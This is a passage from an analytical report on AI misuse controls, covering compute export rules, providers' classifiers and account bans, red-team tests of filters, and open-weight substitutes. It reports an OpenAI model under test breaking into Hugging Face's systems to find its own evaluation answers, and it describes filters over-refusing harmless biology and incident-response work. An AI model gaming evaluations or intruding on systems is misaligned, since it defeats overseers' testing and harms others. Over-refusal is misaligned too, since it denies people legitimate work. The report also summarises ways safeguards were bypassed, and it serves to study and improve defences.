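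The new licence duty also gives firms more protection for honest mistakes, because it depends on "knowledge", whereas a US builder could break sanctions without knowing it. In export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is very probable, so a provider can't escape the duty by refusing to look. A provider that made proper checks but was fooled by good forgeries should have a decent defence. Providers may be less safe over their past conduct, because BIS has made what Morrison Foerster calls "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers were legal.

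Sanctions law also protects firms unevenly. The emergency powers statute shields a firm from lawsuits over what it does in good faith to comply, which helps a firm that refuses a customer by mistake. A firm that mistakenly serves a sanctioned customer may still have to pay a penalty, so a cautious provider will refuse customers it is unsure about.

Customers who are refused have few ways to appeal. A Tornado Cash user could wait for another builder, or sue and wait more than two years, as the plaintiffs in *Van Loon* did. Under the November rule, the exporter or data centre applies for the licence, so a customer depends on a provider being willing to apply. Companies on the Entity List can ask BIS to remove them. Suing would be harder than it was for the Tornado Cash users, because they relied on a law that lets courts review agency decisions, and Congress exempted most export control decisions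 from that law.

The government can reverse export controls more easily, and it has often done so. In September 2025, BIS extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. BIS (2025) suspended that rule within weeks, until 9 November 2026 unless it extended the suspension. Quick reversals limit the harm from a bad rule, but they also discourage providers from spending money on checks they may not need a year later.

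### Objections and replies

Companies object to the cost. Axios' *How a wonky Commerce rule could disrupt AI companies* (2025) reported warnings that checking for half-owned subsidiaries could be a significant burden. The usual reply is to check only large customers. At $2 per chip-hour, a customer with 760 H100s pays about $13 million a year, so even a $50,000 investigation of its ownership would cost less than half a percent of that. But the November limit is an aggregate, so a data centre may also have to check smaller Chinese customers in case they exceed it together.

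Privacy is less of a problem when a rule concerns only ownership and the number of chips, because the provider doesn't need to read anyone's code or data. But the November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that suggests products or videos, and a provider can't easily tell whether a customer is training one of these or a chatbot. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, trains both. The provider would have to accept the customer's word, inspect its work or refuse its business. Accepting its word would protect privacy best but would make the exemption easy to abuse.

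Customers may also go elsewhere. Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Put Thailand’s 750-Billion-Baht Data Centre Pipeline* (2026) warned that the rule could affect Thailand's plans by restricting the computing its data centres can offer Chinese companies. BIS tries to prevent such a shift by applying the restriction to the chips wherever they go, so that a Thai or Brazilian provider has no advantage over an American one abroad. It also threatens import restrictions and other penalties against countries that tolerate evasion. This should work as long as customers need chips made with US technology, but it gives China more reason to replace them. China has also threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

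The objection about lawful uses is harder to answer. BIS justifies the November rule by citing weapons, spying and cyberattacks, but a data centre also needs a licence to provide a Chinese bank with 1,000 H100s for fraud detection. BIS can reply that it reviews applications case by case and leaves small users alone. That helps only if BIS decides quickly and providers bother to apply. A provider with plenty of other customers could turn the bank away to avoid applying.

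## How well model providers' filters and account checks work

Model providers can read every request, so they can refuse some and answer others. They use four main controls: bans on customers from certain countries, identity checks for risky abilities, automatic filters on requests and answers, and account reviews that can end in a ban.

### Checking who the user is

Anthropic doesn't offer its models in some countries, including China, but companies from those countries kept getting access, for example through foreign subsidiaries. In September 2025, Anthropic extended the ban to companies controlled from those countries, wherever they operate. According to Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), this includes any company more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there.

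To enforce this ban, Anthropic has to trace owners through holding companies, as data centres abroad now do under the BIS rule. But a model provider has many small customers, and a thorough ownership check could easily cost more than a small customer pays. The ban is probably most effective against large companies that want a contract in their own name.

An order from the US government in June 2026 was much harder to comply with. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75* described Fable 5 as significantly more capable than Anthropic's earlier public models. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended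 both models for everyone, including Americans, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after almost three weeks offline.

Providers can also keep a model open to everyone and reserve its riskiest abilities for people they have vetted. This is common in cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes an identity-check programme for security work that the company launched in February 2026. By April, OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, and it had a more permissive model for them, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets access. OpenAI still restricts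 some requests from verified users.

Anthropic has similar programmes for security teams and life scientists, and it offers its Mythos 5.2 model only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Like customer checks at cloud providers, these checks can't show what a verified customer will do. They also shut out honest people who can't easily prove what they do, such as students and amateur security researchers.

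### Filtering requests and answers

Most users never go through such a programme, so providers also run classifiers, automatic systems that estimate whether a request or an answer is prohibited. The provider blocks any request or answer that scores above a threshold. Fable 5 users get a notice when this happens, and a less capable model answers instead. Ethereum had no equivalent fallback, since a builder can't include a weaker version of a payment.

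Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that it thinks are probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. At release, Fable 5's filter blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. The filter still blocked requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research.

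The 85% figure shows that the first filter was very broad. It doesn't show that the new one is accurate, because a filter that blocked nothing would have cut the number by 100%. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier missed.

### Reviewing accounts and banning users

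Some misuse is easier to recognise afterwards. In May 2025, Anthropic described using more powerful classifiers offline to look for attempts to get around its real-time filters. Providers can also review an account's full history and other accounts that seem connected to it.

On 8 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind two covert influence operations, one from Russia and one from Iran. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls them "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre's local employees apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and used them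 to place nearly 100 articles, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the first group used ChatGPT anyway. A filter on individual requests might not have helped much either. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reported that the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and that in most cases OpenAI didn't see them making campaign material with it. A single request to tidy up a progress report looks like ordinary office work, so OpenAI probably needed to read many such requests together to understand their purpose.

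Account reviews often come too late to prevent harm. The Russian operators claimed to have used a fake email address in a deception in May. OpenAI's announcement came five months later, although the company may have closed some accounts earlier. Banned users can also come back. OpenAI exposed the Russian operation "Stop News" in October 2024, and a year later it was banning accounts trying to produce content for the same operation, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025).

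### Matching a list and judging a request

An address is either on the sanctions list or not, so two Ethereum builders with the same list will agree on whether it is listed. Outdated lists were often the reason relays let sanctioned transactions through.

Model providers have to judge what a request is for, but a vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack could send exactly the same question, and no filter could tell them apart from the text alone. Anthropic gives two examples of why good and bad uses of biology are hard to separate. People who develop live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and the scientists who developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

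A provider can mistakenly allow a prohibited request or refuse a harmless one. With a given classifier, it can reduce one kind of mistake only by accepting more of the other. It can also choose a simpler rule. "No biology" is much easier to apply consistently than "no help with biological weapons", which is roughly why Fable 5 was released with such a broad filter. Builders that refused every Tornado Cash transaction made a similar choice, because they could recognise the mixer's address but could not tell who was using it to launder money.

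### What tests of the filters found

In January 2026 Anthropic published a detailed test of its filters for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, ended up with has two stages:

1. A "probe" scores the conversation while the model is writing its answer. It is a simple calculation on the model's own internal activity, so it costs almost nothing. For one mid-sized model, the probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier.
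2. If the score is high enough, a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the conversation. The system combines the two scores and stops the answer if the result is above a threshold.

The first stage can flag conversations liberally because it only passes them on and doesn't refuse them. Over a month of real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5, Cunningham and colleagues found that the first stage escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the complete system flagged 0.05%. They measured this in a "shadow deployment", in which a filter runs alongside the live service without affecting users' answers.

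Cunningham and colleagues also paid testers to try to get past four versions of the filter and obtain detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. They counted a high-risk failure when a single technique worked on more than five of the eight, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Filter | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | Test attempts | High-risk failures | Share of real traffic flagged |
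|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading requests and answers together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in cost. Anthropic's original filter added 23% to the cost of running the model. If the last-generation filter in the table added the same amount, the newest adds less than 1%, so cost is no longer a good reason for a large provider not to filter.

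The evidence that the newest filter is also the hardest to get past is much weaker. If it had failed as often as the two classifiers in sequence, testers would have found an average of 1.7 failures in 198,000 attempts, with about a 50% chance of finding one or none. At the last generation's failure rate, that chance would still have been about 12%. These calculations assume the attempts were independent, which they weren't, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds.

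Still, the testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the newest filter, and no technique they found produced detailed answers to all eight questions. Needing that much effort would put off many casual users. The result is weaker evidence that the filter would stop a well-funded group with months to spend, and Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that experts outside the paid programme found widely effective techniques against the two classifiers in sequence.

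The improvement for ordinary users was also smaller than the paper's main comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final filter's 0.05% with the 0.38% of traffic that the original filter refused. But their own version of the last-generation filter flagged only 0.073%, and both intermediate versions flagged less than the final one. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which an average over all traffic can hide because most users never ask about science.

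None of these percentages is a true false alarm rate, because a flagged request may really have been prohibited. To measure both kinds of mistake, researchers need examples whose correct labels they already know. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which gave three Claude models 844 records containing toxins and harmless biological sequences. Sometimes the models refused to assess a sequence at all:

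| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet 5 refused slightly more toxins than Opus 4.8 but more than five times as many harmless sequences. At these rates, if a laboratory submitted a million sequences, 1,000 of them toxins, Sonnet 5 would refuse 64 more toxins than Opus 4.8 and about 310,000 more harmless sequences. Haiku 4.5 refused almost no harmless sequences, but it also failed to refuse any toxins.

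These models come from the same company, so a provider's name isn't a good guide to how strictly a particular model filters. A refusal doesn't prove that a model recognised a toxin, since it may have refused because the subject was sensitive. The test used sequences, and refusal rates for questions in plain English could be very different.

The June 2026 export controls followed a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. Anthropic later reported that it had trained a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only that known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the classifier would block new ones.

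### Why most flagged requests are harmless

Even a very accurate filter will mostly flag harmless requests if prohibited ones are rare. Suppose a provider receives 100 million requests, and 1,000 of them are prohibited. Its filter catches 95% of the prohibited requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- It stops 950 prohibited requests and misses 50.
- It also flags about 100,000 harmless requests, which is 0.1% of 99,999,000.

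Fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is prohibited. The filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless requests, but it receives 100,000 of them for every prohibited one, so it flags about 100 harmless requests for each prohibited request it receives.

Anthropic's published figures lead to a similar conclusion. At a flag rate of 0.05%, its filter would flag 50,000 of the 100 million requests. If only 1,000 requests were prohibited, 98% of the flags would be mistakes even if the filter caught all 1,000. The actual number of prohibited requests isn't public, so the share of mistakes could be higher or lower.

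Whether this is acceptable depends on what the provider does after a flag. Giving 100,000 people an answer from a slightly weaker model seems justified if it stops 950 serious attempts to build a weapon, but closing all their accounts or reporting them to the police would be far too harmful. It also matters who the 100,000 are. If the mistakes were spread evenly, a user who sends 20 requests would have about a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. In practice, the mistakes fall mostly on people such as biologists and security researchers, some of whom may find the model useless for their work.

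The provider could run every flagged request through a second classifier that also catches 95% of prohibited requests but wrongly flags only 1% of the harmless ones it receives. If the two classifiers make their mistakes independently, the provider stops about 903 prohibited requests and flags only 1,000 harmless ones, so nearly half of the final flags are now correct. The second check removes 99% of the false alarms, but it also lets through 47 or 48 prohibited requests that the first had caught.

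It is optimistic to assume that the classifiers' errors are independent, though, because if one wrongly flags a harmless question about growing viruses, another often will too. If the second classifier wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless requests that the first had wrongly flagged, about 20,000 false alarms would remain, and only about 4% of the flags would be correct.

The second check should therefore work as differently from the first as possible. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempted attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. This is good evidence that different methods miss different attacks, but the researchers didn't test whether different methods also raise different false alarms.

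**Using account history.** Suppose that the 100 million requests come from 5 million accounts, each sending 20, and that 50 of the accounts send all the prohibited requests. The provider keeps the original filter but reviews an account only after three flags. Each of the 50 bad accounts gets about 19 flags, so the provider will almost certainly find them all. A harmless account has about a one in a million chance of getting three flags, so the provider will review only about six harmless accounts.

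The provider's staff now have to review 56 accounts instead of about 101,000 requests. At an hour per account, that takes 56 hours, whereas five minutes per request would have taken more than 8,000 hours. Staff can also consider context, such as a user's job as a pharmacologist, which might explain repeated questions about poisons.

Again, the mistakes won't be independent. Suppose 5,000 of the harmless accounts belong to virologists and security researchers, and the filter wrongly flags 5% of their requests. About 380 of them would get three flags, far more than the 50 bad accounts. Identity checks could help, because the provider could verify these people in advance and apply a looser filter to them. But anyone who lied to pass the check would get the looser filter too.

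Account history doesn't help with a user's first request, and one answer may be enough to do harm. A provider also sees only what happens on its own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) describes how people who misuse AI may use different models at different stages of their work, so each company may see only a few harmless-looking pieces. Account reviews therefore seem best suited to long campaigns like Dark Clark, while questions about weapons need a filter that acts before the model answers.

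### Anthropic's pause on new releases

In November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The pause had delayed some launches.

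This is separate from Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, although Johnson's article conflates the two. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay doesn't affect models that are already available, including Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November. It also reports that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

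The pause is consistent with the good test results from January, because those tests covered only certain weapons and the filter was protecting an older model. The 50 requests that get through in the example above may do little harm if the model only repeats what is in textbooks, but they could be disastrous if the next model can guide a beginner through every step. A filter therefore has to improve as the model does, just to keep the risk the same.

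The pause is fairly good evidence that Anthropic takes its filters' weaknesses seriously, because delaying a product costs money. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to be careful, since the government had forced it to withdraw Fable 5 in June after a filter failure. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists the paused launches among Anthropic's voluntary safety practices, so the company can end the pause when it likes. Amodei gave no error rate in his statement that the classifiers would have to reach first. When the next model comes out, outsiders may struggle to tell whether the filters improved or Anthropic lowered its standard.

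### What outsiders can check

Researchers could check the relays' filters because Ethereum's blocks are public. Model providers keep their logs private, for the good reason that the logs contain people's medical questions, business plans and unpublished code.

On Ethereum, anyone can see a sanctioned transaction that a filter missed, but a quiet refusal is hard to detect. The reverse is true of AI models, because a user can screenshot a refusal, but only the user and perhaps the provider will ever know if the filter misses a dangerous request. Public complaints will therefore tend to make AI filters look too strict, even when they miss many dangerous requests.

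Outsiders can send test requests, as the *BioFirewall* test did with biological sequences. Anthropic also invites security researchers to report weaknesses in Fable 5's cybersecurity filter. But test requests show how a filter handles the tester's examples, not how much misuse gets through. The provider can also change the filter after a test, whereas an Ethereum block stays the same, so anyone can repeat the analysis.

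Reported failures are also hard to compare. Anthropic pointed out in July 2026 that the industry had no agreed way to describe how serious a failure was. In the dispute over Fable 5, the government restricted the model after the Amazon report, but Anthropic considered the failure minor because it found that several weaker models could do the same things. Anthropic has proposed scoring failures on four criteria: how much ability they give an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks they work for, how easily someone could use them in an attack, and how easy they are to find. This would help, but a company shouldn't be the only one scoring its own failures.

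Government testers can see more. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's filters before and after the June changes, and Anthropic reported that they considered both versions "extraordinarily strong". An independent test is better evidence than a company's own, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of this one. OpenAI's reports on banned accounts are similarly limited. They give useful detail about a few selected cases, but those cases can't show how many operations OpenAI missed or how many innocent users it banned.

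Evaluators working inside the company could fill some of these gaps. Johnson reported that Anthropic had given METR, SecureBio and Accenture "employee-like access" to its models. Amodei, whose proposed legislation would require such evaluators, noted that a White House accord had recommended similar steps across the industry. To check a filter's record, evaluators would also need to see samples of real requests, with users' names removed, and be free to publish what they found.

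With that access, they could measure false alarms quite easily. In the example with 100 million requests, a random sample of 1,000 flagged requests would contain about nine that were prohibited, enough to show that the great majority of flags were mistakes. Misses would be much harder to find by sampling, because only about one in 2 million unflagged requests was prohibited.

Evaluators could instead send known prohibited requests through ordinary-looking accounts, without warning the staff who run the filter. If they sent 200 and the filter caught 190, they could be fairly confident that it caught between about 91% and 98% of requests like those. They would have to keep writing new requests, because a provider could train its filter on the old ones and score well without getting better at stopping real misuse.

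## What users can still get from suppliers that do not filter

When most large Ethereum builders excluded Tornado Cash transactions in August 2023, one willing builder, Titan, was enough to get those transactions into blocks quickly. An AI user refused by one company can also look for a willing supplier. They could download an open-weight model, go to a foreign provider or a reseller, use their own chips, or join a network that pools computers from many owners.

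### How good the downloadable models are

On 3 December 2026 the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that it scored 337 on an index of general ability, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

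Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The gap grows by a day for every day without a better open release, so figures taken on release day make open models look closer to the frontier than they usually are.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. In May, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, was about eight months behind. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private tests probably better reflect what a user would notice.

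It's unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models are about 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. It also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. That seems doubtful, because the average gap in Epoch AI's data grew slightly over a similar period.

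Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking, the use that worries governments most, are fairly close together. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

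### Who can run them

Many of these models are too big for an ordinary computer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up 550 gigabytes even at half a byte each. They would just fit on a server with eight H100 chips, which rents for $16 an hour at $2 per chip-hour. A company or a criminal group could easily pay that. People with only a home computer have to wait longer, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer chips match the frontier within a year or less.

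Users who don't want to run a server can pay a company that hosts open models. This gives the company the power to read and refuse their requests, but other hosts can offer exactly the same model. If one host refuses a request, the user can send it to another, just as a transaction that one Ethereum builder excludes can be included by another builder.

Chinese developers also sell access to their own models, often very cheaply. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated cyberattack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

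Foreign suppliers may filter requests too. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, as the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. These systems don't seem to have been very strong. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques all failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but British and American government testers got similar results with Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards didn't stop it from attempting to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw).

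Users can also lose access to foreign services. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Such restrictions would cut off future models and hosted services, but not copies people have already downloaded.

Foreign cloud providers could also rent chips to customers that American providers refuse, but probably not enough for a frontier training run. The head of one AI security company told Axios that China lacks the "bleeding-edge chips" to develop a competitive frontier model (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026).

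A reseller can give a customer access to a closed model after the provider has banned them, but the customer's requests still pass through the provider's filter. Resale therefore weakens rules about who may use a model more than rules about what they may ask it. The House committee says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers on a large scale. Resale can also hide where an open model came from. Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, launched its Composer 2 model and only later disclosed that it was built on Kimi.

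Networks that pool chips from many owners look the most like Ethereum, because no single company controls the work. They are also the weakest of these substitutes for large training runs. One such network trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet in 2024. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, which took about 6×10^22 operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. Newer networks may be much bigger, but a run of 10^26 operations would take about 1,700 times as much computation as INTELLECT-1 did.

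Pools can also run trained models, though passing data between distant computers slows each answer. Someone who only wants to query a model would do better to rent a server.

### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairs of two House committees, published the results of a seven-month investigation, which they announced in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). The report examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, and says that American businesses are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and competitive with leading American systems.

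Airbnb runs versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One version helps Airbnb with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them, which is part of a larger system, could take six months.

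Neither company had paid a Chinese developer anything, so sales figures can badly understate how widely people use these models. A government couldn't stop their use by blocking payments. Export controls wouldn't help much either. Z.ai is on the BIS Entity List, but anyone can still download what it has released.

The committees mainly worry about dependence. They compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small carriers bought that equipment because it was affordable, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees think a model would be harder to trace because users can adapt and rename it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reported that none of the three firms immediately responded to a request for comment.

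The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it without the developer's permission or help, and DoorDash said it could switch away from most of its models. But the report is good evidence that open models can do a lot of ordinary commercial work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, likewise judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and other multi-step tasks that had driven Anthropic's revenue growth. A user refused by an American provider could therefore still get a capable model.

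### Why a substitute model is not like a substitute builder

All Ethereum builders add to the same ledger, so a Tornado Cash deposit worked the same in a block built by Titan, which did not filter, as in any other block. The user lost only a little time. Switching AI suppliers can be a greater loss, because the substitute model may be weaker, slower, or not available until months later.

The difference can be large for the hardest tasks. In July 2026, AISI and CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3, which was about to become the strongest open-weight model for hacking. They asked it to write exploits for 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. It never achieved the most serious result, an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target. The strongest American models, tested with their safeguards off, achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

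The gap was smaller in a simulated attack on a company's network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. An attacker with a one in ten chance of success who tried ten times would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. Real companies would be harder to attack repeatedly because they have security staff and alarms, which the simulation lacked.

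For a task within its abilities, a weaker model may therefore be as good as the model that refused. Mozilla similarly finds that either kind of model will do for ordinary work tasks of up to eight hours. Filtering at the best providers mainly affects tasks that only the best models can do, and each new open release leaves fewer of them.

### What a few months are worth

Filtering on Ethereum typically delayed a payment by seconds, or by a few minutes if nearly every builder filtered. The delay barely harmed Tornado Cash users or helped the Treasury.

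A delay of several months in the spread of a dangerous ability can be much more valuable if defenders use the time. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated exploits by itself, and withheld it from general release (Chmura 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). The trusted defenders who did get access found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About five months after the announcement, GLM-5.3 offered similar abilities to anyone who downloaded it.

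Suppose that a new closed model can find 10,000 serious flaws and that defenders get it first. They spend a month checking the results and preparing fixes, and then protect users from 2,500 flaws a month. An open model with the same ability arrives after the gap in the first column:

| Gap between closed and open model | Flaws fixed in time | Flaws left for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 10,000 | 0 |
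| 4 months | 7,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 months | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 months | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| 1 month | 0 | 10,000 |

The first month is spent on preparation, so the benefit shrinks faster than the gap. A four-month gap leaves three months to fix flaws and a two-month gap leaves one, so halving the gap cuts the number fixed in time by two thirds. With a one-month gap, withholding the model achieves nothing, even though the delay is still thousands of times as long as the typical wait on Ethereum.

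The example favors defenders in one respect, because a fix protects people only once they install it, and attackers can use a published fix to locate the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working exploits, for roughly $1,000 each, from Firefox fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users. So when an open model catches up, some flaws that defenders are still fixing may be easier to attack than the ones they haven't found.

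Delay is also more useful against some threats than others. Developers can fix a program in days or weeks, but stockpiling a new vaccine may take years, so four months' warning of a biological threat would help much less. And if a filter refuses defenders as well as attackers, much of the delay is wasted because the defenders can't use the model to prepare.

The House committee argues that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. Barry's estimate of 6 to 7 months suggests that the gap remains. But the committee has a point if it means that relying on the gap is unsafe, because six months may be too short for a hospital or a small bank to replace old software.

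### Do filters push people to unfiltered models?

If users can get the same service from suppliers that do not filter, strict filters at a few large firms could drive away honest customers while doing little to stop criminals. The clearest case of a filter driving someone away involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. Staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with commercial models, which refused because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines instead.

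The filters on public services had hindered the defenders but not the attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Fortune (2026) reported that the switch to a Chinese model drew more attention than the break-in. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the intruder was an OpenAI model under test that was looking for the answers to its own evaluation.

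Hugging Face said that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and recommended that defenders have their own model ready before an incident. The switch also kept the log and the stolen credentials it referred to on the company's computers, which even a perfect filter on a hosted model couldn't have done.

SecureWorld's *China's GLM-5.2 Just Matched Mythos on Bug-Finding* cites a security researcher and a former export control official who argue that restricting American models doesn't slow the spread of dangerous abilities if rivals release comparable ones. Z.ai argues that strong tools should be available to smaller security teams and not left to a few closed-model companies. In a letter to DoorDash, the House Select Committee on China and its partner committee said that America needs its own open-weight models so that defenders don't have to choose between "expensive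 or restricted U.S. models" and Chinese ones.

Price is another reason to use open models. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", and Mozilla found that the best open model cost about 60% as much as the leading closed model. Companies like Airbnb might well use open models even if no American provider filtered anything, so the popularity of these models is weak evidence that filters drove users to them.

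In June 2026, export controls took Fable 5 offline for almost three weeks. The suspension could have shown whether refusals drive people to open models, but Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in the middle of it, on 16 June. Any jump in open-model use could therefore also have come from people trying a strong new model. A better test would compare groups of users before and after a provider tightened its filter for only some of them.

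The evidence about criminals is also incomplete. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions with a Chinese open-source tool powered by a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House committee. But the attacker may have preferred an open model even if other suppliers did not filter, because a private copy leaves no account history for a provider to review. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe considers this privacy a large part of the danger, since criminals could use a model at every stage of an attack without anyone watching.

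Filters are still useful even though criminals can switch to suppliers that do not filter. Some criminals won't know how to run a large model, and others will need abilities that open models don't yet have. But a determined attacker has more reason to switch than a casual one, much as North Korean hackers moved to other mixers while many ordinary users seem to have given up on mixing. Filters will therefore probably work worst against the people it is most important to stop. The Hugging Face case better supports loosening filters for verified defenders than loosening them for everybody.

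### Large training runs

Someone who wants to train a new frontier model has the fewest alternatives. A cluster of 29,000 chips can't be downloaded the way a model can, and pooled computing networks are still far from able to replace one. If the few cloud providers with enough free chips all refused, the customer would probably need to build its own data centre, which would be slow and expensive and would require chips that a government may control.

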